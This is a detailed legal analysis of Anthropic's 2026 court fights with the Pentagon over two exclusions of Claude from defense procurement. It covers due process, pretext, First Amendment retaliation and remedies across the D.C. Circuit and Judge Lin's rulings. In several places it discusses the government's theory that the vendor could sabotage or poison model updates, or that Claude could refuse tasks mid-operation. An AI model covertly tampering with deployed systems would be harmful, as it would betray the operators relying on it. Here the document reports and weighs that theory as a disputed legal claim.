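The government can answer that it urgently needed to keep Claude out of more systems, but that removing it from systems troops were already using would take time and might itself be dangerous. This distinction is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have stopped its own new purchases for a month without using section 4713. The government's argument is stronger when applied to contractors, who might have kept building Claude into military systems during that month.

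The D.C. Circuit majority did not treat the exclusion as a stopgap. It rejected Anthropic's argument for narrower measures, writing that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each main contractor used Claude. Avoiding that work may be a good reason for a broad exclusion, but it does not explain why the exclusion had to come before Anthropic could reply.

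Michael's email raises a similar difficulty. On the same day the Pentagon told Anthropic that its exclusion had already taken effect, it was still negotiating and was prepared to keep using Claude if the company signed a contract. The government could say that it made sense to keep talking because a signed contract would have ended the danger faster than any formal procedure.

Anthropic argued in its brief that Hegseth did not qualify for the exception. It cited D.C. Circuit decisions about a similar exception in the APA, which lets an agency issue a rule without public comment when it has "good cause". The court has read that exception narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission claimed that a fund paying for captioned telephone calls was about to run short. The court rejected that justification because the commission had not made factual findings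 showing that the threat was real.

Those cases help Anthropic but don't settle the question, because they concern rules for whole industries, and a captioning fund raises different concerns from a weapons system. Section 4713 also lets the agency head determine whether an urgent interest exists, which suggests that a court should give his determination some deference. In April, all three judges on the panel recognized that the meaning of an urgent national security interest was a novel and difficult question, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

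### How the D.C. Circuit ruled on the statutory right

The majority decided the statutory claim without answering that question. Morse says the panel upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds, which is a fair account of the result. But Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that any error in skipping the notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority wrote that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" inside the Pentagon, it "can no longer show prejudice" from not being heard earlier.

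The majority had better evidence of harmlessness than courts usually get, because Hegseth had heard Anthropic's side and had not changed his mind. Judges normally have to guess what an official would have done after hearing the other side.

The timing makes that evidence less convincing. Before he answered Anthropic, Hegseth had told the public that his decision was final, and government lawyers had defended it in a brief and at oral argument. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the refusal came 15 days after the argument and one day before both sides had to file additional briefs. Reversing himself then would have meant giving up the case. The refusal also came 76 days after the Pentagon sent its materials. Anthropic took part of that time to reply, but 76 days is long for a decision that supposedly could not be put off for 30 days in March.

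The Supreme Court has recognized that officials are less open to persuasion once they have acted. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board fired a security guard for failing to disclose a felony conviction, which he said he had thought was a misdemeanor. The court held that he should have had a chance to explain before he was fired, partly because the employer still had discretion at that point. Anthropic cited the case in its brief, along with *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit held that accepting public comments on a rule already in force did not make up for the agency's failure to invite them earlier.

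A larger problem is that the majority's approach makes the right to advance notice very hard to enforce. If a later reply cures the error, an agency with no emergency ends up in the same position as an agency with a real one. A supplier could avoid this only by getting a court to suspend the exclusion before the agency finished reconsidering it. Anthropic asked for that in March, and the court refused in April. By September, the majority held that intervening events had removed the harm.

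In the government's defense, Congress told courts to overlook errors that make no difference, and that rule will sometimes leave a real violation without a remedy. A supplier can also challenge the refusal to reconsider, as Anthropic did in its second petition. If Anthropic's reply had contained something that no reasonable official could ignore, the court could have overturned the refusal as arbitrary.

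Judge Henderson thought section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion at all, so she did not need to rule on notice. When the court joined the second petition to the first in June and ordered another round of briefs, she noted that she would have denied the request for additional briefs.

### Stigma-plus and the Hesai ruling

Due process protects life, liberty and property, and a company's good name is not obviously any of these. Two Supreme Court cases help explain when an official label deprives someone of a protected interest. *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971) concerned a law that let officials post the names of people they considered excessive drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them liquor. The court held that these people were entitled to be heard before their names were posted. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police circulated a flyer listing a man as an active shoplifter. The court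 held that he had no due process claim, because the flyer had damaged his reputation without changing his legal rights.

Lower courts call the resulting test "stigma-plus". It requires that the government both harmed a person's reputation and took away a benefit to which the person had a legal right.

The D.C. Circuit applied this test on August 18, 2026, in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar, a laser sensor that driverless cars use to measure the distance to nearby objects. It challenged the Pentagon's decision to put it on the list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the listing harmed Hesai's reputation and also made it "automatically ineligible for certain government contracts and forms of financial assistance".

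The second part of that holding matters to any federal contractor. A company has no right to win a government contract, but it does have a right to be considered for one on the same terms as everyone else. The D.C. Circuit called losing that right the "prototypical example" of a sufficient change in legal status.

The court then said that unless the Pentagon showed a "particularized need" for urgency, it had to notify Hesai before labeling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material it planned to use, and let the company rebut that material at least in writing. A general appeal to national security does not establish that need. The D.C. Circuit had earlier required the same of the State Department when it designated foreign terrorist organizations. The requirement is modest because the government can withhold classified material and does not have to hold a hearing.

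The day after the ruling, Anthropic sent the judges in its own D.C. Circuit case a letter attaching a new decision, which was almost certainly *Hesai*. The government responded a week later, on August 26.

### How Judge Lin applied Hesai

Judge Lin ruled on August 27, nine days after *Hesai*, and relied on that decision throughout her discussion of due process. She saw "no principled basis" for treating a section 3252 designation differently from the Pentagon's list or the terrorism designations, and wrote that the government had not offered one.

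On reputation, Judge Lin pointed out that section 3252 applies to an "adversary", so the Pentagon had officially called Anthropic one. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, the president accused the company of putting American lives at risk. The government replied that Anthropic had not really suffered, citing news reports from April and June about its growing revenue. Judge Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already blocked the government's actions by then, so the growth did not show what would have happened without the court's protection.

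Anthropic also met the second part of the test, because it had lost the right to compete for federal work and to work with defense contractors. The government objected that some agencies had not yet carried out the president's order when Judge Lin blocked it. She answered that what the government had told agencies to do mattered, not how quickly they did it. Because this established a liberty interest, she did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts.

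Judge Lin then had to decide how much process the company was due, and when. Courts use a balance from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without a hearing. A judge weighs three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistake under the procedure the government used, and how much an additional safeguard would help;
3. the government's interest, including the burden of that safeguard.

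The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge because it thought that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and that he could wait for a hearing until after the payments stopped. So under the balancing test, the government does not always have to hear from the affected person before it acts.

Judge Lin called Anthropic's private interest "undoubtedly significant". She accepted that a real and urgent security interest could weigh just as heavily for the government, and wrote that she could not balance the two in the abstract.

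The risk of a mistake was the most important factor. A chance to reply is most useful when the government may have got a simple fact wrong, and Anthropic could have corrected Michael's main error, about the company's access to models already in use, in a short letter. Judge Lin cited *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), in which the president had ordered a company owned by two Chinese citizens to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have let the company see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

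Judge Lin found no urgency on the government's side. Even the risk of a sabotaged future model did not require immediate action, because the Pentagon decides when to install new models.

The government argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration afterward or go to court. Judge Lin replied that the government needed a "strong justification" for acting first and had not given one. The government also argued that following section 3252 was enough, because that law lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons in some cases. Lin answered that a statute cannot excuse the government from the Constitution, and that nobody had shown secrecy had prevented a warning here.

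Judge Lin's order on the due process claim covers more agencies than her ruling on section 558(b). Five agencies won on section 558(b) because they had taken only interim steps, but lost on due process because they had started to comply before Anthropic had any chance to object. This part of the ruling looks vulnerable on appeal. The rule she applied requires a hearing before a "final deprivation", and suspending access while waiting for guidance may not be final.

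The government could also argue that the violation was harmless. Judge Lin took much of her framework from *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), which concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. The Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury had given the charity too little notice of its reasons, but it left the designation in place because it was confident that better notice would not have changed the result. Anthropic has a better answer than the charity did, because the government gave up the memo's central claim after the company explained the technology.

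### Whether the two rulings can be reconciled

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to provide notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion instead of before.

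Part of Judge Lin's ruling does not conflict with this. She also considered the Presidential Directive and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, neither of which gave the company a way to object within the government, even afterward. A court could accept later notice for the section 4713 determination and still find that those two orders violated due process.

The two formal exclusions are more alike, though the procedures that followed differed. Section 4713 requires the agency head to consider a reply even after an urgent exclusion, and Anthropic received a decision. Section 3252 has no such requirement. Anthropic had only the appeal offered in Hegseth's letter, and Judge Lin blocked the designation on March 26, before the thirty days were up.

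That difference does not fully reconcile the rulings, because under Judge Lin's approach even a very good procedure after the decision comes too late unless the government had an urgent reason to act first. The majority found such a reason and she did not, although both were reviewing decisions that the same Secretary made about the same company on the same day, largely based on the same memo.

The different definitions of risk might explain some of the two courts' disagreement. The risk of covert sabotage came mainly from models the Pentagon had not yet installed, while Claude could openly refuse a task at any moment in a war. But Claude had been refusing some tasks for as long as the Pentagon had used it, and the Pentagon planned to keep using it for up to six more months, so the courts probably just disagree about how urgent the risk was.

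The majority's ruling must also be consistent with *Hesai*, because one panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another. The cases differ in urgency. The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024, and the ban on contracting directly with listed companies took effect only in June 2026, so the Pentagon could hardly claim it had no time to send a letter. Claude, however, was already in military systems during a war. The label may also be less damaging under section 4713, because the majority reads that law to allow a supplier with "noble intentions" to be a supply chain risk.

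*Hesai* requires a specific showing of urgency, and the phase-out and the March 4 email both weigh against one. A conflict with an earlier panel's decision is a recognized ground for rehearing en banc, so Anthropic has an argument for rehearing that does not depend on what "manipulate" means. Winning on that argument would help the company much less than winning on the definition. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Iranian group in 2001, it left the terrorist designation in force while the State Department heard the group's response. The Pentagon already has Anthropic's response, so it could correct the same error in about a month and exclude the company again.

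## Whether the stated reasons were supported or a pretext

An agency that has statutory authority and follows the required procedures can still lose in court if its reasons do not hold up. Anthropic argued that the evidence did not support the Pentagon's stated reason, a supply chain risk, and that this reason was a pretext to hide the real one. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed on both points about the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit majority, reviewing the section 4713 determination, thought the evidence was ample and the Pentagon's real reason was legitimate.

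### The State Farm test

The modern test for arbitrary action comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal rule required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 the responsible agency revoked it, reasoning that most carmakers would choose belts and that many drivers would detach them. The Supreme Court held that the revocation was arbitrary because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. The Court did not decide whether airbags were worth the money.

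Judge Lin held that the section 3252 designation failed this test because Hegseth's reasons were implausible and contrary to the evidence, and because he had probably ignored the less intrusive measures Congress told him to consider. The conflict with the evidence was mainly over Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

The government later denied that the designation had depended on that claim. Anthropic replied, in a filing that the legal news service MLex quotes, that the designation was "more arbitrary" if the Pentagon had known all along that the company lacked such access. That is a fair point, because an official who knew this would have approved a reason he knew was wrong, rather than simply misunderstanding the technology.

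The D.C. Circuit had much of the same evidence but considered a different question. Anthropic argued in its opening brief there that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems", according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), but the majority read section 4713 as not requiring him to. The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion in the limits that Anthropic admits training into Claude, Claude's past refusals, and the dispute over the overseas operation. An agency will usually pass the State Farm test when the company concedes the central fact, as Anthropic did by admitting that it trains in those limits.

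### When a court may look behind the stated reason

Courts rarely ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one. The main exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department had requested it to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Voting Rights Act explanation was contrived.

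In the same opinion, the court held that the evidence supported adding the question. A finding of "ample support" therefore does not by itself defeat a claim of pretext, because a decision with enough evidence behind it can still fail if the official gave a false reason for it. But the court said that a decision is not unlawful just because the official also had political motives or a policy preference. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, wrote that the court had never struck down an adequately explained decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

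Unlike Ross, whose real motive stayed hidden, Hegseth announced his grievance to millions of people. The government can argue that he concealed nothing, since he objected to Anthropic's "veto" in his post and Michael repeated the objection in the memo. Anthropic claims that the fear of sabotage, which Hegseth did not mention in the post, was contrived.

### The evidence of pretext

Judge Lin inferred that the Pentagon had produced its analysis to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already reached. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished his risk assessment on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. Nearly every document supporting it dates from those last two days or from the lawsuit. The one exception is a vendor's report that came two days after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the designation. The rest of the file covers several years of Anthropic's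 work with federal agencies and records no supply chain concern about the company.

The government answered that Hegseth was entitled to hold a preference before the formal review, which it called an "ex ante preference". It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), which concerned a policy of returning some asylum seekers to Mexico while their cases were pending. After a court rejected the Biden administration's first attempt to end the policy, the homeland security secretary reconsidered and reached the same result with a fuller explanation. The Supreme Court did not hold his known preference against him. Judge Lin replied that the homeland security department had taken six weeks over a question it had already considered once, compared with the Pentagon's two business days.

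Speed alone proves little, because an official who thinks troops are in danger should act quickly, and by that Monday Michael had been dealing with Anthropic since December. Anthropic gains more from how the two decisions differ. Whether to keep an immigration policy is largely a matter of preference, and voters expect a new administration to have its own preferences. Section 3252, however, requires the Secretary to find that a particular danger exists, and Hegseth announced that finding before his department had written down any reason to believe it.

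Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Judge Lin pointed out would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. The government could answer that a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy, and that Hegseth made both threats to remove the same restrictions. Making both threats makes sense as bargaining, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to supply a model against its principles has more reason to tamper with it than a willing supplier does.

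Michael's email of March 4, which said that a deal was "very close", raises a similar problem. Two days earlier he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but if Anthropic were a saboteur, signing a contract would not have made it safe. The email was not in the Pentagon's file. Judge Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith, having already found significant evidence of pretext in the file itself, and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on the email.

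She also counted as evidence of pretext the government's shift from the risk that Anthropic would interfere during operations to the risk that it would poison updates. Mongan argued in July that the government changed its theory only after the company showed that it could not control models already in use. This evidence is weaker, because lawyers drop arguments that turn out to be wrong, and Michael's memo had already mentioned tampering before delivery. The change may reflect a hasty analysis more than a dishonest one. Still, if the danger of interference in mid-battle had really driven the decision, one would expect the government to be more troubled by losing that rationale.

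The final piece of evidence comes from after the designation. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports around that time said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. The White House budget office was reportedly drafting protocols for agencies to use it.

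At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude. According to Parloff, Harlow objected that the answer would involve confidential information and events after the designation. The judge suggested that what people do later can reveal what they intended earlier. Harlow said he was not authorized to give a substantive answer that day and later asked for a week to prepare a response. In her ruling, Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

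Several things could explain this. Judge Lin's injunction had by then suspended the section 3252 designation and the president's order. White House officials may not have shared Hegseth's view, and Harlow said the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and would finish by September 30. Officials might also accept more risk in a tool for finding software flaws than in a weapons system. But anyone who seriously expected Anthropic to poison its models would hesitate to let one of them inspect critical software.

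Judge Lin relied on the Defense Production Act threat and the Mythos talks in the constitutional part of her ruling, where she could look beyond the Pentagon's file. She based her finding of pretext under the APA mainly on the timing, the thin file, the missed steps and the Pentagon's changing reasons.

### How much deference national security requires

The government argued generally that judges should not second-guess security officials. Judge Lin quoted *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". But the government won that case, and the Court accepted its prediction that even teaching terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully could help them commit violence. Judges may therefore defer heavily to officials' predictions and still hold that the Constitution limits how officials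 act on them.

Deference also assumes that the official actually made the judgment he wants the court to respect. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, compares Anthropic's case with the Trump administration's actions against several law firms, in which courts refused to let the government use a claimed security reason as cover for retaliation. It contrasts the Pentagon's claim about sabotage with the clearance and contract the department had earlier given Anthropic.

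A 2026 Ninth Circuit decision may help the government more on appeal. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, unions challenged an executive order that ended collective bargaining at many agencies on national security grounds. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks about the unions, but the court held that the president would have issued the order anyway. Judge Lin distinguished the case because the government had put its hostility toward Anthropic in the orders themselves. That is plainly true of the two social media posts, but less obviously true of the section 3252 designation, a formal document in neutral language, although Michael complained about Anthropic's dealings with the press in the attached memo.

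The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment and less to its language. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the case history of the D.C. Circuit suit. Reason quotes the majority as writing that rhetoric like that in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. This is partly reasonable, since officials often insult people online and a decision can be sound despite an insult, but Hegseth's post also contained the order to make the designation.

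### Retaliation as a limit on authority

Congress cannot authorize an agency to punish protected speech, so a designation imposed for that purpose is unlawful even if it meets every condition in the statute. Both courts held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. They also held that the government's measures were serious enough to count as retaliation if that speech had caused them, but they disagreed about whether it had.

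| Evidence | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without trouble | The usage restrictions were not new either, and had caused no trouble | The Pentagon did not object to the advocacy |
| Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26, and Hegseth acted the next day | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted because negotiations had failed |
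| Hegseth's post | An attack on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology | A complaint about a refused contract term |
| Talks continued after Anthropic spoke publicly | Some officials sought a deal while others made an example of the company | The Pentagon was not retaliating for speech |

Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused to sign and criticized the government publicly, so the timing fits both the stated reasons and a pretext. The government said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. Judge Lin replied that nobody in the record had raised a supply chain risk while the dispute was still private.

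Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports the government here, because it demanded that Anthropic agree to his terms, not that it stay silent. In April the full panel, including Judge Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus for the determination", in the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. Thayer, whose brief supported the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that it may become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

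Judge Lin thought the government had undermined its own account by saying it feared secret changes whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. That inference seems strained, because Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid them that way, and Michael's email suggests the offer was still open on March 4. The email therefore weakens the government's claim that it feared sabotage, but supports its claim that the dispute was about the contract.

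The risk assessment is harder for the government to explain. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had used the negotiations for its own "public relations". Even if Hegseth's insults were only rhetoric, these complaints are part of the official reasoning. Harlow defends considering Anthropic's speech by arguing that speech can be evidence of intent, which makes it difficult to maintain that speech played no part.

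The courts also differed on what each side had to prove. Under Ninth Circuit law, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that speech caused the exclusion, and found no causal connection. An agency with mixed motives is more likely to lose under the Ninth Circuit's rule.

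Judge Lin decided the First Amendment claim on summary judgment. A month later, two D.C. Circuit judges accepted the government's explanation for the designation on a very similar record. The government can argue to the Ninth Circuit that this shows a genuine dispute about motive, which should have ruled out summary judgment. Anthropic can reply that both sides agreed the case was ready for decision on the written record, and that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower set of actions. Even if the government won this argument, the APA ruling could survive, because a judge deciding an APA claim reviews the agency's decision instead of finding facts as a jury would.

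The D.C. Circuit's narrower review explains part of the split. That court had only the section 4713 determination before it, while Judge Lin considered the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation together. Harlow urged her to assess them separately because the officials had different powers, but Mongan said they were too entangled for that. The breadth of the two bans looks more like punishment than protection, since a fear of compromised military software does not explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using Claude.

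That breadth also affected how much freedom the government had. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher after balancing his right to speak against the board's interests as an employer. Courts have since extended that test to government contractors. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply to measures reaching far beyond Anthropic's contracts. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test, because the measures went well past any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk. When she asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

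The Pentagon's reason for acting has different consequences under the two statutes. If it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, that supports the section 4713 determination, since the D.C. Circuit majority treats a supplier's limits on its product as a supply chain risk. The same reason would not support the section 3252 designation on Judge Lin's reading, because that law does not cover open disagreements about contract terms. The Pentagon would then have relied on a factor Congress did not mean it to consider, which is arbitrary under *State Farm*. If the Pentagon acted because Anthropic criticized it in public, and would not otherwise have done so, neither statute can justify the exclusion, however broadly a court reads "manipulate".

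## Which court reviews each designation, and what remains in force

The judgments in California and Washington both stand because neither court had power over the designation the other reviewed. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products under section 4713, but it can no longer rely on the section 3252 designation. An injunction also blocks the two wider bans.

### Why one dispute went to two courts

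Under section 1327 of title 41, only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges under section 4713. Judge Lin therefore could not have set aside the section 4713 determination. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the same rule in September when it held that her decision does not control review under the 2018 law.

Petitioning the D.C. Circuit directly removes a level of review. The losing side in a district court can appeal as of right, but a supplier that loses before a D.C. Circuit panel can only ask the full court or the Supreme Court to take the case, and both usually refuse. This route did not narrow the arguments available to Anthropic, which raises much the same objections in its March petition as in its California complaint.

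Section 3252 does not name a special court for review. Subsection (c) limits review only if the Secretary has used his separate power to withhold the reasons for an exclusion. In that case, nobody may challenge the exclusion "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". The Secretary must also tell affected parties no more than is needed to carry out the exclusion, alert other agencies that may face the same risk, and keep those notices confidential.

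The quoted phrase could bar every lawsuit, or it could bar only bid protests, whether a company files them with the Government Accountability Office or in court. The narrower reading seems more natural, because "bid protest" comes first and appears to apply to both forums. That reading also fits *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. The outcome of Anthropic's case did not depend on which reading is correct, because the government had made its whole record public.

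The D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction was also in doubt. Section 1327 allows challenges to a "covered procurement action", but a determination under section 4713 is only the finding that permits such actions. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction and whether the government had yet directed or taken any specific covered procurement action. If the government had not, the D.C. Circuit could not have heard the case yet, and no other court could have heard it at all.

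The Pentagon's conduct made that outcome hard to defend. It had told Anthropic that it would take every kind of action the statute lists, and by April it had canceled contracts and barred subcontracts. The panel decided the merits in September, which it could do only if it had jurisdiction.

The D.C. Circuit decided two petitions. No. 26-1049 challenged the determination itself, and No. 26-1162 challenged Hegseth's June 3 refusal to reconsider it. Anthropic probably filed the second because it had asked the Pentagon to reconsider while the first was pending, which put the first at risk of dismissal. In *Wade v. FCC* (1993), the court dismissed a petition because the person who filed it had also asked the agency to reconsider, so the agency had not finished with the matter. A new petition filed after the refusal avoided that risk.

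### The March injunction and the April refusal

On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked both directives and the section 3252 designation, along with any instructions to employees or contractors that would further them. The court required Anthropic to post a $100 bond.

The order restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the two social media posts, and left the agencies free to do anything that would have been lawful then. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other AI providers if it followed the ordinary rules. She delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek relief from a higher court. The government appealed on April 2, when the seven days ran out, but never asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay.

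Anthropic then needed the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 determination as well, but the panel refused on April 8. Courts decide requests for a stay under *Nken v. Holder* (2009) by considering whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The panel, including Judge Henderson, decided on the balance of harms alone, without saying who was likely to win.

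The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it eventually won. But they considered its interests "primarily financial". They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that it had not shown that the government's actions had made it more cautious about speaking during the lawsuit. They also cited Amodei's statements against the company. He had said publicly that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that Claude was second in the App Store.

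On the other side, the panel weighed the burden on the military of having to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards, and the two had recently disagreed about which operations the usage policy allowed. The panel added that their relationship had deteriorated to the point where Amodei had called the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies".

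The panel's description of the burden is questionable because suspending the determination would not have made the Pentagon buy anything, as Judge Lin's order had just shown. The panel's better point, which it mentioned only briefly, is that the military also uses Claude "through contractors". Without the determination, the Pentagon might have kept receiving Claude inside other companies' products while it rewrote their contracts. A narrower stay could still have spared the military most of that burden.

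The two courts also assessed Anthropic's harm differently. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, the loss of a constitutional right is irreparable harm in itself, regardless of financial loss. The D.C. Circuit looked for evidence that the company had begun to speak less. Judge Lin also weighed the two wider bans, which threatened much more of Anthropic's business.

In a footnote, the panel left open whether it had the power to grant a stay. The government had suggested that section 1327 gives the court no such power. If the government is right, a supplier excluded without notice under section 4713 cannot get the court to pause the exclusion before the final ruling.

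### Why Judge Lin canceled the designation instead of returning it

At the summary judgment stage, the government asked that if Judge Lin found the designation and the Hegseth Directive unlawful, she send them back to the Pentagon for correction without canceling them, a remedy called remand without vacatur. In the Ninth Circuit, whether a court cancels an agency's action depends on how serious the agency's errors are and how disruptive it would be to cancel an action the agency might later reissue. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental rule in place because canceling it would have halted work on a power plant and risked blackouts.

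The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing comparable here. The government had been under the preliminary injunction for more than five months and had not shown any harm from it.

Judge Lin had relied heavily on *Hesai* for due process, so she had to explain why she did not follow it on remedy. The D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. She explained that the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors, whereas she had found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority for the contractor ban. The Pentagon could not fix either problem by repeating the process. Her choice of remedy therefore depends on her reading of the statute. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her only about the procedural errors, the government would have a much better argument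 for leaving the designation in place while it corrected them.

The government objected to an injunction on top of vacatur, relying on *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that a court should not add an injunction when vacatur is enough to repair the harm. Judge Lin assumed that the principle applied and held that vacatur was not enough. Canceling Hegseth's two acts would not affect the president's order, which agencies could have started carrying out again the next day.

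She also had to find that Anthropic would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. The company presented undisputed evidence that its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent if the measures returned. To the extent that the government relied on having stopped enforcing the measures, she answered that it was still defending them and had refused to agree to an order against them. The government had stopped only because a court ordered it to, which gave little assurance about what it would do later.

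The relief binds the agencies but not President Trump. It does not cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency in its role as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic never answered the government's objection on that point. Judge Lin refused to delay the permanent injunction for even seven days.

The D.C. Circuit denied both petitions, so it did not need to design a remedy. The section 4713 determination had never been suspended, so the denial changed nothing in practice.

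### What each judgment leaves in force

| Government act | Status | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive | Blocked by Judge Lin's injunction | Agencies may reject Claude for lawful reasons of their own, but may not carry out the president's order |
| Hegseth Directive, including the contractor ban | Canceled and blocked | Military contractors may do private business with Anthropic |
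| Section 3252 designation | Canceled and blocked | The Pentagon cannot use it to keep Claude out of national security systems |
| Section 4713 determination | In force since March | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts |

The section 4713 determination still stands, but the section 3252 designation, which Under Secretary Michael's memo was written to support, does not. Michael's statement in September that the designation still stands is therefore true only of the section 4713 determination.

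The California judgment changes little inside the Pentagon, because section 4713 lets officials exclude Claude from everything the section 3252 designation covered and more. The Chief Information Officer's March instructions to remove Anthropic's products can continue only to the extent that section 4713 supports them. But Judge Lin cannot review actions taken under section 4713, so the Pentagon can avoid her injunction by relying on that section.

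The determination permits exclusions but does not by itself make every use of Claude unlawful. This may help explain how the National Security Agency was reportedly able to begin deploying Mythos in April, while the determination was in effect.

Contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work where their contracts require it, but the California judgment protects their other business from the broader ban in Hegseth's post. This protection matters a great deal to Anthropic because most large technology companies do some work for the military.

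Civilian agencies gained the most freedom. The section 4713 determination does not bind them, so they can buy, keep or drop Claude under the usual procurement rules. An agency may still hesitate to buy from a company the Pentagon considers a national security risk, and no injunction can prevent that. The D.C. Circuit recognized in April that Anthropic's losses could become significant if other agencies followed the Pentagon's example.

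### The appeals

The government's April appeal to the Ninth Circuit now serves little purpose because it challenges the preliminary injunction, which was to last only until Judge Lin decided the case. Both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. To restore the section 3252 designation, the government has to overturn Judge Lin's final judgment. Federal rules allow 60 days to appeal a final judgment when the government is a party. WIRED, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, expected years of appeals in both cases.

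Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on October 13 for rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. The docket listed no ruling on the petition by mid-November, and on November 20 Morse was still writing about what the court might do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic disputes the majority's reading of "manipulate" and argues that Hegseth claimed urgency "in a single conclusory sentence". Anthropic also argues that it received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", and that the majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words when it found no retaliation.

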